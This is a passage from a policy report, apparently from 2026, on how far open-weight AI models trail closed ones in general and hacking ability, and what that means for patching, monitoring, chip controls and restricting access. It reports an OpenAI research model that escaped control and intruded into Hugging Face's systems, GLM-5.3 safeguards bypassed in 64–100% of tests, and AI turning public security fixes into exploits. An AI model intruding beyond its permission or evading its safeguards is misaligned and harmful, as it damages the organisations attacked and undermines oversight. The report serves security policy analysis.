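Small models are also catching up with older large ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Epoch AI gives the hosted version of that Qwen model, released in February 2026, a score of 144.9. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, scores 144.7. Both estimates are uncertain by several points, and a model can do well on tests and still be worse at long, messy jobs. Even so, a model that fits on one home graphics card roughly matched Opus 4.1's score less than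 seven months later.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Analysts usually measure the lag by finding how long ago a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI uses its own general index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses one from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla instead used data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the length of task that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and their task length doubles every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months.

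Two studies covered only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch.

| Source | Skills | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 | General | The best available | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | The best available | About 4.4 months |
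| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The general gap hasn't clearly narrowed. In June, Bogaart and colleagues described it as slightly wider than in October 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Defenders should plan around the shorter figure because it measures how soon a new capability becomes available to everyone.

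The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had narrowed by July 2026. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it only got as far as a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has few such simulations.

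Kimi K3 shows why general scores are a poor guide to a particular danger. At release, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on AISI's simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It still finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders and was therefore easier to attack than a well-run company's.

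These figures compare public releases. Commey warns that the lag between releases differs from the time a particular attacker needs to get a capability and use it. A criminal with stolen access to a closed model doesn't have to wait, while one without enough chips may have to wait much longer.

### Using the lag to fix software

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

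Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August. In the Anthropic tests mentioned earlier, it built working attacks 50 times, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the Donweb blog. That suggests a shorter lag than Barry's six to seven months, though the tests cover a narrower set of tasks. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests.

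Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this using GLM-5.3 and Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including setup. They spent about as much on Chrome without producing a successful attack.

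Ament and colleagues used hosted versions of GLM-5.3, and no provider, including Z.AI, blocked the work. The inference platforms could see every request, but they did no more to stop the work than a private machine would have.

Both browsers now get weekly updates, which may still be too slow. The researchers recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. This is easier for a browser than for hospital equipment, whose owner may have to test an update before installing it.

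Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time. They must put protection in place before attackers get the capability some other way and before its public release:

chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the head start in years, and 1/μ and 1/λ are the average times that defenders need to deploy and attackers need to find a substitute. Commey's example value for λ is 0.95, so attackers need about a year on average. With that value:

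| Defenders' average time to deploy | Two-week head start | Four-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% | 91% |
| 4.8 months | 9% | 50% |

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, and the general lag is four months. The inputs are illustrative, but they show how much of a head start's value depends on patching speed.

### How Hugging Face investigated an intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had picked up the activity. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, and staff wanted AI models to read the whole log and work out what the agent had reached.

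The investigators first tried leading models on commercial services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

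The team switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own servers. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the best American models. Using the model, the team reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data or the exposed credentials left the company.

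The attack had come from OpenAI. Commey recounts that the company's investigation in August found an internal research model mainly responsible, after OpenAI tested hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI, one of the leading labs, had lost control of a model on compute it oversaw. The victim used a model that no leading lab controlled to investigate the attack.

### Is this a reason to leave some compute unmonitored?

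The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both sides of the argument that followed. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, called the claim overstated and said developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. He pointed out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

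The incident is a good argument for letting organisations run models privately, because sending a log full of live credentials to another company creates a second risk during an emergency. Hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to keep records on their own machines.

This case is a weaker argument for publishing the models that are best at hacking. The team needed a model that could read attack logs, and GLM-5.2 was good enough, although it scored less than half as high as GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws. Hugging Face said the case wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised having a capable model tested and ready on one's own servers before an attack.

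Commey suggests two ways to help defenders without releasing a model publicly. A provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, a separate workspace and logs for later review. Or a developer could let defenders run an unpublished model on their own servers. Responders using the emergency mode would still have to send evidence to an outside company, so organisations with the most sensitive systems would probably prefer their own copy. Both options favour organisations that a provider already knows, so a small company under attack for the first time might not qualify.

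Nobody knows how often safeguards block legitimate investigations or how long an exception takes to arrange. Hugging Face didn't run a controlled comparison, so its account can't show how much GLM-5.2 improved on slower methods. A company that runs a model like GLM-5.3 on private compute could still keep its own log of who used the model and for what, and give the log to investigators only after an incident. That would protect its clients' data better than continuous outside monitoring.

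### Chip sales and location checks

A seller can notice an order for 64 data-centre accelerators and ask who will use them, but an order for a few home graphics cards looks like any gamer's. Controls on chip sales are therefore useful for overseeing companies and states but almost useless for overseeing personal machines. They also work slowly. Commey notes that they can hinder the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained.

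Location checks could show whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a message signed by a key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Beijing is roughly 4,300 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 43 milliseconds to reach a chip in Beijing and come back. A faster reply would prove that the chip was nearer to the server than Beijing is.

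Such checks would help officials enforce the November remote-access rule and find smuggled chips, but they would not reveal which model a chip was running. An owner could also disconnect a chip from the internet, and the missing reply would then be the only warning. Requiring the checks for home cards would mean tracking millions of people while learning little about any of them.

### Local runtimes and compressed copies

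Running downloaded weights requires software that loads them and generates text. One of the most widely used programs is llama.cpp, an open-source project that also underlies popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 hardware backends, including ones for Nvidia, Apple and Huawei chips, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026).

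Compression was central to llama.cpp from the start. At four bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 GB and fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Compression also speeds up answers, because moving weights from memory to the processor often takes longer than the arithmetic. One person with a powerful machine can compress a model and share the result, so a download site that removes a dangerous model should also look for compressed copies.

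The project's founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Lee and colleagues argue that the move concentrates control over local AI, because Hugging Face now employs the core maintainers, distributes most of the models and provides the tools that convert and download them. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, plans to buy Hugging Face.

That concentration could help oversight a little. The maintainers could add a warning when someone loads a file whose fingerprint is on a list of illegal models, and applications with their own model catalogues could leave such files out. A skilled user could delete the check from the source code, and older versions would lack it. These measures might still deter people who rely on a simple application, much as a model's default safeguards do. Sending users' prompts back to Hugging Face would be a bad idea, since privacy is one of the main reasons people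 run models locally.

### Criminal law and shared reports

Laws against hacking and fraud apply whether the model ran in a data centre or on a home computer. Some of Britain's new offences, such as possessing a tool for generating child abuse images, apply even if the user never publishes anything. But investigators usually start from a victim, a payment or a seized device, so enforcement mostly comes after the harm. It also does little against someone in a country that won't cooperate.

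Private use also makes it hard to connect a crime to a model. Even with a log of more than 17,000 actions, Hugging Face couldn't tell at first whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release, and saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming predictions, but victims may not know which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to discover and investigate an intrusion.

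Shared reporting could improve the evidence. California's incident reports come from frontier developers, who may know nothing about an attack by someone who downloaded a model. Reports from victims could fill part of that gap if they recorded:

- which model the attacker used, if anyone could establish it, and whether a company hosted it
- how the victim noticed the attack
- whether a hosted model refused to help with the response, and for how long
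- how long the fix took to reach the affected systems.

In July 2026 the White House announced a related effort for software flaws, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It checks flaws found with AI, decides which are most urgent and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey says Gold Eagle has begun taking in reports but has not published how quickly anyone fixes the flaws. Without those figures, there is no way to tell whether it speeds up patching or only adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

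### Does restricting access only delay harm?

Restricting access to a model delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. Well-funded attackers may steal a closed model's weights, imitate it by training on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a foreign release. Volunteers who maintain open-source software usually can't do most of those things. Commey argues that a restriction can therefore delay defenders like them more than the attackers it targets.

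Commey's example assumes that attackers with ample resources need about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 17. For one year of restriction, this gives:

| Group | Would have a substitute anyway | Would gain access only through release |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

Comparing the first two groups favours release, because it would help more of the defenders. The best reason for restriction is that it would make almost all casual attackers wait. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm casual attackers would do and whether defenders would turn access into working protection.

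Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions. Permanent restriction did best in 32% of combinations with a wider range and 8% with a narrower one. The exercise is more useful for identifying which facts to measure than for choosing a policy.

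A restriction can still be useful when attackers can move elsewhere. An attacker who loses an account on an inference platform can run GLM-5.3 privately, but needs several H100s or a heavily compressed copy, and some skill to set it up. That will stop some people and slow others down. The obstacle is shrinking, though. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model was also the weakest.

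Delay is most valuable when defenders have a specific job to finish. Governments could use it to make DNA screening compulsory before capable biology models spread, and software companies could use it to fix flaws found with closed models. Without such work, a delay mostly postpones the harm. Help with fixing software should go first to hospitals, utilities and volunteer maintainers, who are likely to need longer than the few months available. Browser developers need it less because they already ship fixes every week.
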